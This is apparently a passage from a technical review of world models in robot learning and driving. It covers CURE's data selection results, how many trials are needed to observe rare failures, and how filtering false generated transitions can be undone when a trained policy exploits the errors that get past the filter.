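In simulated Language-Table with low coverage, 300 new recordings chosen by CURE reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Trying the actions the model was most uncertain about reduced it only to 0.38, and trying the actions it ranked highest reduced it to 0.34. Spreading the trials evenly reduced it to 0.31, almost matching CURE, because nearly every action needed more data. Giving rare actions more weight in training didn't help at this level of coverage, since the log contained too few of their outcomes to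 learn from.

One trial is weak evidence about rare outcomes. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, five trials will show no slip 59% of the time, and it takes 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Trials can also be dangerous, so nobody would test a predicted crash in traffic. Even in Kim and colleagues' experiment with real robot videos, nobody could try the actions that the robot hadn't taken, so a separate model scored the outcomes of those actions.

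### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a world model generates 10,000 transitions, 5% of which are false, and a filter rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| After the filter | 50 | 8,550 | 0.6% |
| Policy visits the missed errors 20 times as often | 1,000 | 8,550 | 10.5% |

The improvement in the first two rows may not last, because the policy will learn to seek out any missed errors that offer high rewards. Visiting them nine times as often is enough to bring their share back to 5%. Running the same filter again won't remove them, because they will pass again. A fair test would therefore measure the filter on rollouts from the trained policy as well as from the policy that supplied the log.

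The example also assumes an unusually good filter. If the scores of true and false transitions follow bell curves of equal width, the example's filter would score a false transition above a true one about 96.5% of the time. MEND did so 80% of the time in Wall. Under the same assumption, a detector at that level would catch only about 46% of false transitions while rejecting 10% of true ones. That would leave about 268 false transitions, or 3.0% of the filtered data.

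The filter in the table also rejects 950 true transitions, more than twice the number of false ones it catches. This loss matters mainly when it is not random, and many filters are more likely to reject unusual events. Suppose 95 of the true transitions are wheel slips and the filter removes 80% of them. The remaining 19 make up about 0.2% of the true transitions, down from 1%, so the policy learns that the floor is safer than it is. In driving, the same filter could remove the near misses and crashes that AD-R1 and ReSim deliberately add to their training data.

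Reducing the influence of doubtful transitions, as HaWMPO does with rewards, keeps some of this information. Another safeguard is to check a random sample of the rejected transitions in a trusted simulator, or in reality where that is safe. In this example, about 68 of every 100 sampled transitions would be true.
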